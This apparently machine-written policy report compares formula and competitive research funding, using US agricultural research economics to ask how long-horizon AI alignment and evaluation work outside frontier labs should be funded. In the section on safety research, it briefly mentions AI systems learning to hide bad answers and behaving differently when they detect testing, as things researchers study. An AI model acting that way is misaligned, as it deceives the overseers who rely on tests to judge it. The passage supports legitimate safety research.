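# Formula versus competitive funding for AI safety research outside frontier labs

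## The two ways of funding research and why AI safety raises the question

Formula funding and competitive funding are two ways to distribute public money for research. With formula funding, a fixed rule divides a sum among institutions every year, and each institution chooses its own projects. With competitive funding, researchers write proposals, reviewers rank them, and the highest-ranked proposals receive grants for a stated project and period. The United States has funded agricultural research both ways since 1977, through the same department and often at the same universities, so economists have had an unusual chance to compare them.

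Much research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) happens inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Safety research in universities, nonprofits and government institutes relies heavily on fixed-term grants. Some of the problems it studies will probably take longer to solve than a grant lasts, so the choice between formula and competitive funding matters for this research.

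### The kinds of research money

In US agriculture, formula funds are also called capacity grants. Croft (2022), in *The U.S. Land-Grant University System*, a report for the research staff of Congress, describes them as recurring federal appropriations that statutory formulas divide among the states, while local institutions choose the projects. The clearest example is the Hatch funds, $265 million in fiscal year 2026, which go to the state agricultural experiment stations. These stations are the research arms of the land-grant universities, which Congress began to endow with federal land in 1862.

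The main competitive grants come from the Agriculture and Food Research Initiative (AFRI), which had $435 million in the same year. Universities, companies, federal laboratories and individuals may apply. Review panels rank the proposals without regard to the applicant's state.

Core funding pays for an institution's general running and is not tied to a project. One example is the money a state legislature votes each year for its experiment station. In 2000, state governments supplied about $1.1 billion of the stations' $2.2 billion, according to Huffman and Evenson's *Do Formula or Competitive Grant Funds Have Greater Impacts*. A formula may or may not set the amount. Tribal colleges receive core funding by formula from the interest on a federal endowment, with 40% divided equally and 60% divided by the number of Indian students. The colleges can spend it on their own support as they see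 fit.

An earmark is money that Congress assigns to a named recipient without a competition, usually because a member asked for it. Between fiscal 2022 and 2024, Congress funded 43 earmarks, worth $176 million, for the buildings and facilities of federal agricultural laboratories (Congressional Research Service, *Agriculture Appropriations*, 2025).

Those laboratories belong to the Agricultural Research Service, the standard example of a government laboratory system. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) directly employs the service's roughly 2,000 research scientists, at about 90 sites. Supporters value the service for slow work that nobody else would keep up, such as maintaining the national collections of plant, animal and microbial genetic material. Benson (2022), in *Agricultural Research*, reports critics' objection that the service's scientists already have an assured budget when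 they compete with other researchers.

### How US agriculture came to have all of them

Congress created the experiment stations with the Hatch Act of 1887. Every state received the same amount, and its station chose research to fit local needs. Acts of 1906 and 1925 added money on the same terms. The Bankhead-Jones Act of 1935 instead allotted new money by each state's share of the US population, later its rural population, and required states to match the federal money. In 1955 Congress combined these funds under an amended Hatch Act, whose formula still applies in outline.

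All this left the choice of research with the stations and the deans above them. In the early 1960s USDA asked Congress for wider powers to make grants, because block grants gave it no control over the research agenda and its contracts were too narrow for open-ended science. *Earmarked* (Law, Tonon and Miller, 2008) describes how Senate appropriators used the resulting 1965 law to direct money to particular crops. For fiscal 1969 they set aside $1 million for cotton research and $400,000 for soybeans. The majority on their subcommittee included seven southern senators. These "special grants" grew from 2% of USDA's support for outside research in 1970 to 15% in 2002. USDA had wanted to choose the research itself, but it ended up following the wishes of the appropriators, who could cut its budget if it refused. Congress banned earmarks from 2011 and brought them back in fiscal 2022.

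Competitive grants for agricultural research came out of a 1972 report in which the National Academy of Sciences argued that the field had drifted too far towards applied work, and recommended more competition to raise its scientific merit. Congress authorised a competitive programme in the 1977 farm bill, with a ceiling rising from $25 million in 1978 to $50 million in 1982, but appropriations had reached only about $40 million by 1989. The programme became the National Research Initiative in 1990. After two advisory reports called for a separate grant-making agency, the 2008 farm bill created the National Institute of Food and Agriculture to run both formula and competitive funding, and replaced the National Research Initiative with the Agriculture and Food Research Initiative (AFRI). AFRI's appropriation grew from $202 million in 2009 to $445 million in 2022, well short of the $700 million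 a year that the law allows.

According to Law and colleagues, formula funds fell from 87% of USDA's support for outside research in 1970 to 52% in 2002, while competitive grants rose from nothing to 18%. The balance is still disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer* (2026) describes the president's fiscal 2027 budget request as cutting formula funds and expanding competitive grants. USDA's budget tables show Hatch formula funds falling from $265 million to zero, but they also show AFRI competitive grants falling by nearly 4%, so the competitive share would rise only because formula money would shrink faster. On April 30 the House Appropriations Committee instead advanced a bill that kept funding flat for formula programmes and AFRI, according to the ECOP Monday Minute (2026), a newsletter for the agricultural extension services.

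### The Hatch formula, worked through

Under the formula, each state first receives what it received in fiscal 1955, and the percentages apply only to money above that level. Croft gives them as 3% to USDA for administration, 25% for multistate research, 20% divided equally among the states, 26% by rural population and 26% by farm population. The statute, in the U.S. Code, has the same split but slightly looser wording, with "not less than" 52% for the two population parts together and "not less than" 25% for multistate research.

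Suppose Congress adds $100 million above the base, and one of the 50 states has 2% of the country's rural population and 3% of its farm population.

| Part of the formula | Share | Amount in the pot | This state's portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA administration | 3% | $3 million | none |
| Multistate research | 25% | $25 million | left out, depends on joint projects |
| Equal shares | 20% | $20 million | 1/50 = $0.40 million |
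| Rural population | 26% | $26 million | 2% = $0.52 million |
| Farm population | 26% | $26 million | 3% = $0.78 million |
| Total before multistate money | | | $1.70 million |

The District of Columbia and the territories also receive Hatch funds, so the real equal share would be a little thinner.

The equal shares help small states considerably. A state with 0.1% of both the rural and farm populations would get about $0.45 million, nearly all of it from the equal shares. A state with twenty times as many rural people and thirty times as many farm people would get less than four times as much. From 1970 to 1999, federal formula funds supplied on average 55% of the New Hampshire station's budget and 5% of California's.

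The state in the example must match its federal allotment with $1.70 million from non-federal sources, which gives its station $3.40 million to spend. If the state offers less, USDA withholds the difference and gives it to states that have met their match. If a state cuts its own spending because its federal allotment has gone up, its allotment the next year falls by the amount it cut.

The federal share of formula funding is set by rule, but the match depends on each state's willingness to pay. All states meet the match for the original land-grant universities. The historically Black land-grant universities have had their own formula programme since 1977, and USDA may waive up to half of the state match for them. In fiscal 2020, only 10 of these 19 universities received the full match for both research and extension, the advisory service to farmers. Full matching by the states would have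 brought them another $21.5 million that year.

The formula makes a state's share of the money much easier to predict than the amount. The share barely changes from one year to the next because the population figures come from the ten-yearly census, but Congress sets the total every year. By Huffman and Evenson's figures, Hatch and other formula funds for the stations fell from $285 million in 1980 to $160 million in 2003, measured in 2000 dollars.

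### Safety research outside the labs

This report covers two kinds of AI research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A typical question is whether a training method that rewards good answers also teaches a system to hide bad ones. Evaluation research measures what AI systems can and will do, including dangerous things. For example, researchers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

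Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do both. They have good commercial reasons for some of this work, since a product that ignores instructions is hard to sell. The incentive is weaker for work whose benefits come late or go to everyone. A method that made all models safer would help a lab's competitors and the public as much as the lab that paid for it. Economists call such benefits spillovers, and a firm that weighs only its own costs and gains will fund too little of the work that produces them. The likely gaps are therefore in theory, methods for models that nobody sells yet, and careful studies with negative results. In a close parallel from agriculture, Croft notes that a shift from public to private money can pull research towards the most profitable crops and technologies and away from smaller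 crops.

A lab that tests its own model for dangerous abilities has a conflict of interest, because the results may give it a reason to delay the product. Even if its staff are scrupulous, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model lacks those abilities or the test was too easy. A reassuring finding from the lab is also less persuasive than the same finding from someone with no commercial interest.

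Companies also keep some of their research secret, sometimes for good reason. A full account of a safety test can show people how to misuse a model, and a paper on a training method can reveal how a company builds its models. But other researchers cannot check or build on results that stay inside the company. Benson reports the same worry about private farm research, along with doubt that companies will fully develop discoveries that would greatly benefit society but bring little near-term profit.

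I don't think the argument from spillovers proves that a dollar spent on research outside the labs achieves more than a dollar spent inside, because the labs have serious advantages. They have the models, the computing power and the records of how people use their products. Researchers elsewhere often see only what a lab agrees to show them, or work on smaller models whose behaviour may not match that of the labs' models. A three-year project may report on systems no longer in use.

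The argument supports paying outsiders only for what labs are badly placed to provide, above all independent checks and openly published work that isn't aimed at a product.

"Outside the labs" covers three kinds of employer. Universities pay many of their senior researchers from core funds, so a professor whose grant ends usually still has a salary. Nonprofits such as METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, seldom have such funds, so a team may have to disband when its grant ends. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute resemble the Agricultural Research Service, with staff on the public payroll and an agenda that ministers can change. Whether research counts as outside depends on who employs the researchers and who decides on publication. A university project that a frontier lab pays for still counts as outside, though a researcher who hopes for a second grant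 may hesitate to publish an awkward result.

### The question and three yardsticks

Which ways of funding research would best sustain long-horizon work on alignment and evaluation outside the frontier labs? Long-horizon work here means work whose main results come after the three or so years of a typical grant. The evidence from agricultural research and other sciences can be judged on three points.

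One issue is who picks the research questions and which ones get picked. The disputes of 1965 and 1972 were both about this. A safety institute with formula money could follow its own judgement for a decade, but it could also spend that decade on a dead end with no reviewer to object.

Another is stability, meaning how far ahead an institution can plan and whether it can keep its people. Huffman and Evenson point out that many important discoveries take more than ten years, while the competitive grants they studied ran for two to four years and the National Research Initiative seldom funded more than 12% of proposals. Formula funds fell after 1980, so judging stability means looking at what recipients got as well as what the rules promised.

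The last yardstick is social return, the benefit to everybody set against the cost. Agricultural economists estimate it from total factor productivity, the output of farms per unit of all their inputs combined. Benson cites estimates of 20% to 60% a year for public farm research, and Huffman and Evenson find a larger effect on productivity from Hatch funds than from competitive grants. Social return is the hardest yardstick to apply to AI. Nobody has an index of failures that safety research prevented, and no census measures how much safety research a place needs, as farm population roughly does for the Hatch formula. The agricultural percentages therefore cannot be used to forecast returns for AI safety, but the reasons behind them may still apply, such as how much time scientists spend writing proposals and whether local knowledge improves the choice of projects.

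## What economic theory predicts

Economists have compared formula and competitive funding mainly on four points: the burden of applying, how risk affects scientists' effort, who knows which projects are worth doing, and whether the money reaches the best teams. The burden of applying and the effect of risk count against competition, while the main argument for it is that it can move money to better teams. Knowledge about which projects are worth doing can favour either system, depending on the research. Nearly all of this reasoning relies on simple models, so the conclusions depend on the models' assumptions.

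### The cost of applying

Suppose n teams apply for grants, each spends c on its application, and the funder makes k awards of value V. The teams together spend nc and the funder pays out kV, so applying uses up a share nc/(kV) of the money awarded.

If 100 teams each spend £15,000 of staff time competing for eight awards of £500,000, together they spend £1.5 million to win £4 million, or 37.5% of the money awarded. This cost does not appear in the funder's accounts, because the teams' employers bear it.

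The same fraction equals the cost of an application relative to an award (3%) divided by the success rate (8%). If the success rate doubles to 16%, the fraction halves to 18.75%, as long as applications and awards stay the same size. This would happen if half the teams didn't apply, or if the funder added £4 million for eight more awards. Splitting the original £4 million into 16 awards of £250,000 would also double the success rate, but each application would then cost 6% of an award, so the fraction would stay at 37.5% unless teams wrote less for the smaller sum.

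Extra money may not raise the success rate either, because it attracts more applicants. Ottaviani, an economist at Bocconi University, worked out that a bigger budget would lower the success rate if each successive lowering of the bar for funding increased the number of applicants by a larger percentage than the last.

The arithmetic above treats c as fixed, but teams choose how much effort to put into a proposal. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) starts from the simplest case, in which n identical scientists compete for one grant worth v and each scientist's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Each scientist adds effort until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth it. Their combined effort is then equivalent to (n − 1)/n of v, which is half of v with two applicants, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. A random draw would fund equally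 good research without any of this effort.

The 99% figure can overstate the loss to society, because it is a share of what winning is worth to the scientist (v), and society may gain far more from the research. If society gains 10v, a contest among a hundred scientists produces a net 9.01v, about a tenth less than the 10v from a lottery. The comparison also assumes identical scientists, so reviewers have no differences to discover.

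In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2018) model scientists whose ideas differ in value, which the funder cannot see directly. The funder ranks written proposals and funds a fixed share, called the payline. Better ideas are easier to write up well, so a strong proposal is some evidence of a strong idea. Writing proposals takes time from research, though scientists recover part of the loss because writing sharpens their thinking.

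In the simplest case, reviewers rank proposals perfectly, and scientists whose ideas fall below a cut-off don't apply. Those above it must write proposals good enough that a scientist at the cut-off would gain nothing overall by matching them. So when the funder raises the cut-off, every winner has to put more effort into writing. The table uses Gross and Bergstrom's baseline numbers, in which ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1, good ones are rare, and scientists get benefits from writing worth a third of the effort they put in.

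| Share of ideas funded | Cut-off | Average value of a funded idea | Research lost to writing, per award | Net gain per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 7% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The stricter competition funds better ideas but yields less than half the net gain of the looser one. At the extreme, with one award among a great many scientists, the research lost to writing proposals equals the research funded. Real reviewers are less exact, which reduces this loss. When a panel struggles to tell the top proposals apart, more polishing brings little reward, so scientists do less of it. Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers as illustrations rather than estimating them from data, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

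When a grant also brings promotion or prestige, scientists put more effort into their proposals, but the same ideas win. If few proposals are funded, the programme can then do science more harm than good. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that the funder would do better in that case to spread the money evenly among active researchers, which is close to formula funding.

Their other remedy is a lottery among proposals that pass a quality bar. Its efficiency depends only on how many proposals qualify for the draw. Suppose 40 of the 100 teams qualified for a draw of eight awards. A place in the draw would be worth a fifth of a grant, so teams would put about a fifth as much into applying as they would if all 40 were going to win. The drawback is that the funded projects would be weaker on average. Shorter application forms are a poor substitute for a lottery because teams still compete with each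 other. Australian researchers spent more time applying after their national health research council halved its application in 2014.

All this assumes that time spent applying is mostly wasted, which Myers disputes. Scientists can develop ideas while writing a proposal and use or share them even if they lose. In Myers's simple model, the contest is better than the lottery when an hour of applying benefits society more than it costs the scientist. Myers cites a survey in which scientists estimated that 38% of their proposal time fed directly into their scholarship. At that rate, the contest is better if an hour of such thinking is worth more to society than about 2.6 times its cost to the scientist. This is plausible because much of the benefit of science goes to people other than the scientist.

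But an hour of ordinary research brings society the same kind of benefit without the other 62%, so the net effect of applying depends on what it displaces. Myers compared the plans of 2,640 US professors and found that, at a given level of expected funding, those who planned more fundraising did not plan less research. Those who planned more teaching or administration did. But these were forecasts, and only 3% of invited professors completed the survey.

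In alignment and evaluation work, applying for funding is probably most useful when it makes a team write an agenda that other groups can read and criticise. A rejected proposal that is never made public helps only the team that wrote it.

### Scientists who stop applying

The contest models cover people who apply for grants or could apply immediately. An older paper better covers those who give up applying and continue with the resources they have. *Behavior and Productivity Implications of Institutional and Project Funding of Research* (Bredahl, Bryant and Ruttan, 1979), published two years after Congress authorised competitive grants for agriculture, compared project grants with institutional support, meaning formula and state money that a station director distributes.

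In the model by Bredahl and colleagues, a scientist divides the day between research, teaching, seeking money and leisure. Institutional money takes little time to get, but the director has a limited amount. Grant money takes much more time per dollar. Some scientists need little and are satisfied with the director's allotment, while others find grants worth pursuing. Between them is a group the model calls "immobilized", who want more than the director can give but find that getting even the first grant dollar takes too much time.

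The immobilised scientists substitute their own labour for equipment and staff, so they do more theory, use more of other people's data and run smaller experiments. They also teach and consult more. An AI researcher in the same position would probably choose questions that fit a small computing budget, whether or not those were the important ones.

Moving money from institutional support to grants can discourage more scientists from applying. The director's allotment shrinks, which pushes more scientists to compete and lowers each one's odds. The extra grant money raises the odds again, so the net effect is uncertain, but Bredahl and colleagues thought that scientists who dislike risk might well be put off. They also noted that more effort seems to each scientist to bring in more money, although the total for all scientists is nearly fixed. In 1978, a programme with $15 million received more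 than 1,100 proposals requesting over $200 million.

Bredahl and colleagues expected that, over time, some scientists would specialise in winning grants and hire others to do the research, and that directors would have less uncommitted money for problems that mattered locally. They did not measure any of this, but they show that counting the hours spent on applications misses some of the drawbacks of competitive grants, because it leaves out people who never apply.

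Their middle group exists only where there is institutional money to fall back on, which safety nonprofits seldom have.

### Risk and effort

Huffman and Just's *Setting Efficient Incentives for Agricultural Research* (1998) applies principal-agent theory, which studies how to pay someone whose effort you cannot observe, to this question. The principal is a research funder or administrator, and the agent is a scientist. Outsiders can't observe how hard a scientist is thinking, and they can't reliably infer it from results because a diligent scientist may be unlucky.

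The funder offers a guaranteed payment plus a share, β, of the value of the result. A higher share draws out more effort. It also exposes the scientist to luck, and a scientist who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. Balancing the two, Huffman and Just get

β = 1 / (1 + φkσ²)

where φ is the scientist's dislike of risk, k is how costly effort is to the scientist, and σ² is the variance of the result, a measure of how much depends on luck. If φ and k are both 1 and luck plays no part, the scientist should receive the full value of the result. With a variance of 1 the best share is a half, and with a variance of 4 it is a fifth. In the limit the best contract is a plain salary. Effort falls along with the share, so anything that adds risk without improving the research does harm.

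Huffman and Just argue that moving from formula funds to grants adds risk for scientists, who no longer know whether they will have the money to finish what they start. They also argue that grant competitions reward proposals rather than discoveries, which tempts scientists to promise a lot and deliver little. Their third objection is that scientists write proposals during working time that their state or an earlier grant has already paid for.

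Their remaining objection is that a small panel that favours safe, familiar approaches reduces the variety of results. In research the best result usually matters more than the average. Farmers, for example, plant the best crop variety and ignore the rest. Two equally able scientists working separately on one problem will on average produce a best result about 0.56 standard deviations better than either would alone. This gain disappears if their results are perfectly correlated, so a panel that makes results more alike loses part of it.

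The same reasoning can justify treating identical scientists differently. If two people work on one problem under strong incentives, the funder pays both for extra effort but uses only one result. It may do better to give one a strong incentive and the other a mostly guaranteed income. The second scientist costs less and still has some chance of making the discovery. Widening the gap in incentives helps only up to a point, because that chance shrinks as the gap in effort grows, and extra effort from someone already working hard costs increasingly more.

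Huffman, Norton and colleagues (2006), in *Winners and Losers*, applied this to whole funding systems. They recommend keeping both formula and competitive funding, as an investor holds different assets, so that scientists vary in how strong their incentives are and how long their problems take. This lowers discovery risk, their term for the danger that society's research spending produces little of use.

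Competitive grants resemble the strong incentive in the theory only if past results weigh heavily in the next award, because that incentive is a payment for results and a grant pays in advance for a plan. Huffman and Just also compare competitive grants with an ideal contract, which a formula system may not offer. By the same theory, an experiment station that guarantees everyone's budget and never checks the work would perform poorly, since fully insured scientists have little reason to work hard. Both men worked at universities with experiment stations, which stood to lose from cuts in formula funding. They said they would be proved wrong by evidence that competition removes enough weak scientists and projects to outweigh the added risk, and noted that hardly anyone had looked for it.

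For safety research, the useful term is σ², the noise in measured results. Even at the end of a project, it is often hard to tell whether an alignment method has changed a model's goals or only its behavior under test. When results are that noisy, the theory implies that funding should be mostly guaranteed. Others can check the results of an evaluation project sooner, so a larger share of its funding could depend on performance. The argument about risk is also stronger for nonprofits than for universities, because nonprofits have less core funding.

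### What a director knows and what a panel knows

A station director knows things that never reach a proposal, such as which scientists are careful, which failed experiment deserves another year, and what worries local farmers. Huffman and colleagues give examples of high-payoff work that a national competition would probably have passed over, including cultivation methods for wild rice in Minnesota and blueberry varieties in Maine, Michigan and Vermont. They add that directors can act quickly. When a new wheat rust appeared in Kansas, scientists with flexible money could start working on it, whereas a large multi-year grant commits a scientist to the proposed work.

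A national panel can compare proposals from all over the country and notice when several groups are accidentally doing the same experiment. It can also give weight to benefits that cross state lines, which a director answerable to one legislature has little reason to do. According to *Financing, Organizing, and Managing the Agricultural Research Portfolio* (1995), from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, other states often adopt one state's results, so state-level arrangements tend to provide too little research of wide use.

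The director therefore chooses better when the benefits are mostly local, when the facts that determine a project's worth are hard to write down, or when speed matters, while the panel chooses better when the results are useful elsewhere or when judging them takes expertise that one institution lacks. Bredahl and colleagues warned that a strong director may become authoritarian and a weak one may give in to whichever department head has the best local connections. Huffman and Just thought a small committee would typically have a narrower idea of good research than the scientific community as a whole.

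Most alignment research does not depend on local conditions in the way that agricultural research can depend on local soil. A method for detecting deception in a language model is useful wherever people use language models, which favours funding by a panel. But a research director's knowledge of people and unfinished work is as valuable here as in agriculture, and so is speed, because a new model can make a planned experiment pointless. This suggests letting outsiders with a view of the field choose the broad problems and the institutions, and letting the institutions choose the projects.

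### The case for selection

The arguments so far lean towards stable money, but even if they are all right, competition could still be the better system if it picks projects well enough. In the example with 100 teams, suppose the £1.5 million of staff time would otherwise have gone into research of average worth. Competition then breaks even with a formula if the projects it picks are 37.5% better per pound than those the formula would have supported. At a success rate of 16%, they would need to be less than 19% better. In a field where a few groups do most of the work that matters, a competent panel could easily beat either figure.

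Formulas are not designed to direct money to where it would do the most good. The Hatch formula allocates funds by rural and farm population, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) called such criteria essentially political. As circumstances change, an old formula sends money to less useful places, and nobody inside the system has a strong reason to object. OTA acknowledged that competition costs more to run but judged it relatively efficient because it expected the alternatives to waste more on the wrong research. It also warned that a badly run or corrupted competition could be worse than the formula.

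Guaranteed money can also make an institution complacent, as Bredahl and colleagues conceded. A station may spend years filling gaps in the literature or answering routine questions for its usual clients. Competition brings in people from outside the system, such as a biologist at a private university with an idea about plants, whereas a formula that funds only institutions already in the system excludes them.

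In agriculture, the best-known statements of the case for competitive grants are the Pound Report, the 1972 National Academy of Sciences report that led to such grants, and the Winrock Report, which the Rockefeller Foundation published in 1982. *Competitive Grants and the Funding of Agricultural Research in the U.S* (Rubenstein, Heisey and colleagues, 2000) summarises their reasoning that farm productivity could keep growing at its historical rate only with breakthroughs from basic biology, which research on particular crops in particular places would not produce. Both reports therefore called for more peer review and more competition. The Winrock Report also argued for shifting from formula funds to competitive grants, with the emphasis on basic biology and biotechnology, and for keeping the United States ahead in biotechnology.

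So the reports wanted to change what research was done as well as fund better scientists, and critics attacked that choice. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, Buttel warned in 1986 that competitive grants could shift public money towards the goals of private biotechnology firms and away from the research with the highest social return. Others doubted that competition was the only way to prevent complacency. Huffman and colleagues point out that scientists on formula funding must still publish to advance. Bredahl and colleagues suggested putting users of the research on boards of directors, and argued that major research universities could judge their own scientists' projects better than an agency in Washington. They did not object to competitive grants that remained a small share of total funding and were used to explore new research opportunities.

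The critics' replies weaken the case for replacing formula money altogether. They are less persuasive against competition for money that no existing institution has a claim on. AI safety funding is largely of this second kind, because the field has no network of century-old stations whose past work could justify a formula, and new groups are still entering it.

But selection depends on who applies, and Adda and Ottaviani show in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* how the rules for sharing a budget among fields can distort who does. Many large funders, including the European Research Council, give each field money in proportion to the applications it attracts, so that every field has the same success rate. This rule stops panels from inflating their scores to win money for their own subject, much as grading on a curve stops teachers from giving too many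 top marks.

If the success rate is 20% and reviewers in one field judge perfectly, then of 100 researchers, only the 20 who know they will win apply. The field's budget shrinks in proportion to its applications, so it now has four grants. Sixteen of the 20 then drop out, and so on until nobody applies. In a field where reviewers disagree a lot, weaker candidates still have a chance and keep applying, so funding shifts to that field. Even when judgement is imperfect everywhere, fields where reviewers disagree more tend to draw more applications and more money at the expense of fields where they agree.

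Adda and Ottaviani tested this using a change in the European Research Council's rules. Until 2014 the council divided its money in proportion to applications within each of three broad domains, and afterwards it did so across all of them. Funding for the social sciences and humanities then rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%. To measure noise, they used reviewers' grades from the Research Council of Norway. Fields whose noise was one standard deviation higher gained about 0.4 standard deviations in applications and budget share. The Norwegian grades are a proxy for disagreement among the European panels, but comparing fields before and after the change gives good evidence that researchers respond to their odds of winning a grant as the theory predicts.

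Putting the fields into one panel reverses the bias, because accurate reviewing spreads scores out and the field where reviewers agree takes most of the top places and grants. A single panel for AI safety would probably face this problem, since reviewers are likely to agree more about a well-defined evaluation project than about a theory of alignment that may take ten years to prove right or wrong. The evaluation projects would then take most of the top places even if the theories were worth as much on average. A funder can avoid this by setting a separate budget for each kind of work before applications arrive.

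## Spending records: what each kind of agricultural money paid for

The theory predicts that competition will move money towards the strongest institutions and the subjects that national reviewers value, and that formula money will change less from year to year. Economists can use USDA's inventory of the research it pays for to compare these predictions with actual spending, though not with what the research achieved.

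### What the money studied

Rubenstein and colleagues used the inventory for 1983 to 1997 to compare four kinds of USDA money that went to experiment stations and other state-level institutions, such as forestry and veterinary schools. The four kinds were formula funds, competitive grants, Congress's special grants, and cooperative agreements, through which USDA's own research agencies pay outside scientists.

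Formula funds kept nearly the same mix of subjects throughout. In 1997, 33% went to research on farm production, 21% to pests and diseases, about 14% to natural resources and 10.5% to communities and the environment. Competitive grants were much narrower at first, with almost 70% going to farm production. By 1997, about 42% went to production and about 24% to pests and diseases, while the share for nutrition and consumer health had fallen from 16.5% to about 7%.

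More than a third of the competitive money for production went to biology and statistical methods that concerned no particular crop or animal, which were a much lower priority for the other three kinds of money. So competition did bring some of the basic biology that the reports of 1972 and 1982 had asked for. Almost 18% of special grant money went to communities and the environment, a larger share than for the other kinds, mostly for work on pollution, fish and wildlife.

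Stations traditionally use formula money for salaries and long-running research programmes, as Benson notes. This probably explains why the money is steady, since a station can't easily turn a dairy scientist into a soil chemist. A competitive programme can change direction with its next call for proposals. The agricultural programme added an emphasis on biotechnology in 1985, according to Huffman and Evenson's *Determinants of the Demand for State Agricultural Experiment Station Resources* (2003). An AI safety team that needs ten years on one theoretical problem would be better off with formula money, while a funder that wants quick work on a new kind of AI system would do better with a new competitive call.

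### Why a newer analysis seems to disagree

The Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems, estimates in *Public Agricultural Research Is Drifting Away From Farm Productivity* (2026) that about 60% of Hatch formula funds are "productivity-oriented", compared with about half of the funds from AFRI, today's main competitive programme. The 1997 figures seem to show the opposite, with production plus pests and diseases taking 54% of formula funds and 66% of competitive grants.

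Much of the conflict comes from how the two sources categorise research. Rubenstein and colleagues used USDA's list of research goals, which puts much basic biology under farm production. The Breakthrough article does not define "productivity-oriented", but the term seems to include pest control, because the article applies it to nearly 70% of a small pest-management programme. It may well exclude biology that isn't aimed at a particular crop. Without that biology, the competitive figure for 1997 drops to 52% or less. The formula figure would also fall, but by less, so the two would be close.

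The two sets of figures also cover different programmes. AFRI must spend at least 30% of its money on projects that combine research with teaching or extension, and 40% of its grant money must go to applied research. It also funds many recipients outside the state institutions that Rubenstein and colleagues counted. Comparing the figures therefore can't show that competitive money moved away from farm production after 1997. Both sets do show that competitive grants pay for more basic science.

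The Breakthrough Institute also reports that the stations as a whole gradually cut production's share of their research from about two-thirds in the 1970s and 1980s to about half now, as they added work on nutrition, environmental protection and economics. The fourteen steady years in the USDA inventory therefore don't mean that local control fixes an agenda permanently.

### Which states got it

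Rubenstein and colleagues measured how unevenly each kind of money fell across 49 states. Their main measure, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squares of the states' percentage shares:

H = S₁² + S₂² + … + S₄₉²

The index is the sum of the squares of each state's percentage share. If all 49 states get the same amount, each has 2.04% of the money and the index is 49 × 4.16 = 204, its lowest possible value. If four states get 7.5% each and the other 45 split the remaining 70% equally, at 1.56% each, the index is 4 × 56.25 + 45 × 2.42 = 334. If the leading four get only 4% each and the others split the rest equally, it is 221.

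In 1997, the top four states for each type of funding received about these shares, 30% of competitive grants and 16% of formula funds. The actual indices were higher, at 439 and 256, because shares also varied among the top four states and among the other 45.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized recipients that would produce the same value, which is easier to picture. The second measure, the Gini coefficient, is half the average gap between two states' shares, divided by the average share. It is zero when all states get the same amount. In 1997, the average gap was 57% of the average share for formula funds and about 100% for competitive grants. The third measure is the percentage of funds that goes to the top four states.

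| Money, 1997 | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal states | Gini coefficient | Top four states' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 204 | 49 | 0 | 8% |
| Formula funds | 256 | 39 | 0.29 | 16% |
| Cooperative agreements | 382 | 26 | 0.49 | 27% |
| Special grants | 436 | 23 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Competitive grants | 439 | 23 | 0.50 | 30% |

Formula funds were the most evenly spread on all three measures in each of the four years examined. Competitive grants, awarded by review panels, had the highest Herfindahl index every year, but by 1997 special grants, awarded by politicians, had nearly the same index and a higher Gini coefficient. The two were about equally concentrated, but in different states. Of the money each state received from these four sources, competitive grants made up 37% to 39% in New Jersey, California and Wisconsin, special grants made up 32% to 39%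 in North Dakota, Washington, Michigan and Hawaii, and formula funds made up 91% in New Hampshire.

An uneven spread can be reasonable, since Iowa has far more farming than Rhode Island, so it matters why some states get more. Rubenstein and colleagues ran a regression on each state's percentage of the year's competitive grants, for 48 states over 15 years. With other factors held constant, having a biology programme in the national top ten was associated with a share almost 2 percentage points higher, enough to roughly double the average state's 2.1%. The increase was only about 0.3 points for a biology programme ranked 11th to 30th, 0.9 points for a top-ten agricultural science programme, and about 1 point for a hundred more agricultural scientists with doctorates.

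The size of a state's farm sector mattered much less than having a top biology programme. An increase in a state's share of national farm sales from 2% to 4% was associated with a share of the grants about 0.2 percentage points larger, a tenth of the effect of a top biology programme. This fits Buttel's warning that competitive grants would favour states with more advanced biology research.

The regression has two weaknesses. The biology rankings date from 1997, the end of the period, so grants from the 1980s may have helped build the departments that later ranked highly. Also, states whose best biology programme ranked 31st to 50th got less than states with none in the top 50. Quality is unlikely to explain that, so the rankings may reflect some other difference between the states.

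Huffman and Evenson's separate study of the stations' revenue from 1970 to 1999 supports the main finding. They found that the share from federal grants and contracts was 6 to 7.5 percentage points lower where the university's biology faculty fell below the top rating. The share from formula funding hardly varied with the rating.

This had little effect on the overall geographic distribution of funding by 1997, because competitive grants were only 15% of the money in the four categories and the other kinds offset them. Rubenstein and colleagues expected that moving large sums out of formula funds would change the distribution. A purely competitive fund for AI safety would probably go mostly to places that already have leading computer science departments. That would suit a funder who wants the best work soon, but one who wants new centres of expertise would have to fund them deliberately.

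### How hard the grants were to win

The National Research Initiative, AFRI's predecessor, funded 5% to 12% of proposals in the mid-2000s, according to Huffman and colleagues. AFRI provided 19% of the money that applicants requested in fiscal 2022 and 2023, according to the Breakthrough Institute. The share of dollars funded matches the share of proposals funded only if funded and unfunded applicants request similar amounts, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

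More than 70% of the applications that AFRI's reviewers recommended went unfunded because the budget ran out. If applicants asked for similar sums, reviewers must have recommended over 60% of all applications, including more than half of the unfunded ones. Panels in that position are mostly ranking good proposals against each other, which they find harder than rejecting bad ones.

By the earlier arithmetic, if each application takes effort worth 3% of an award, applicants' total effort is worth roughly 16% of the money awarded when 19% of applications succeed, 25% when 12% succeed and 60% when 5% succeed.

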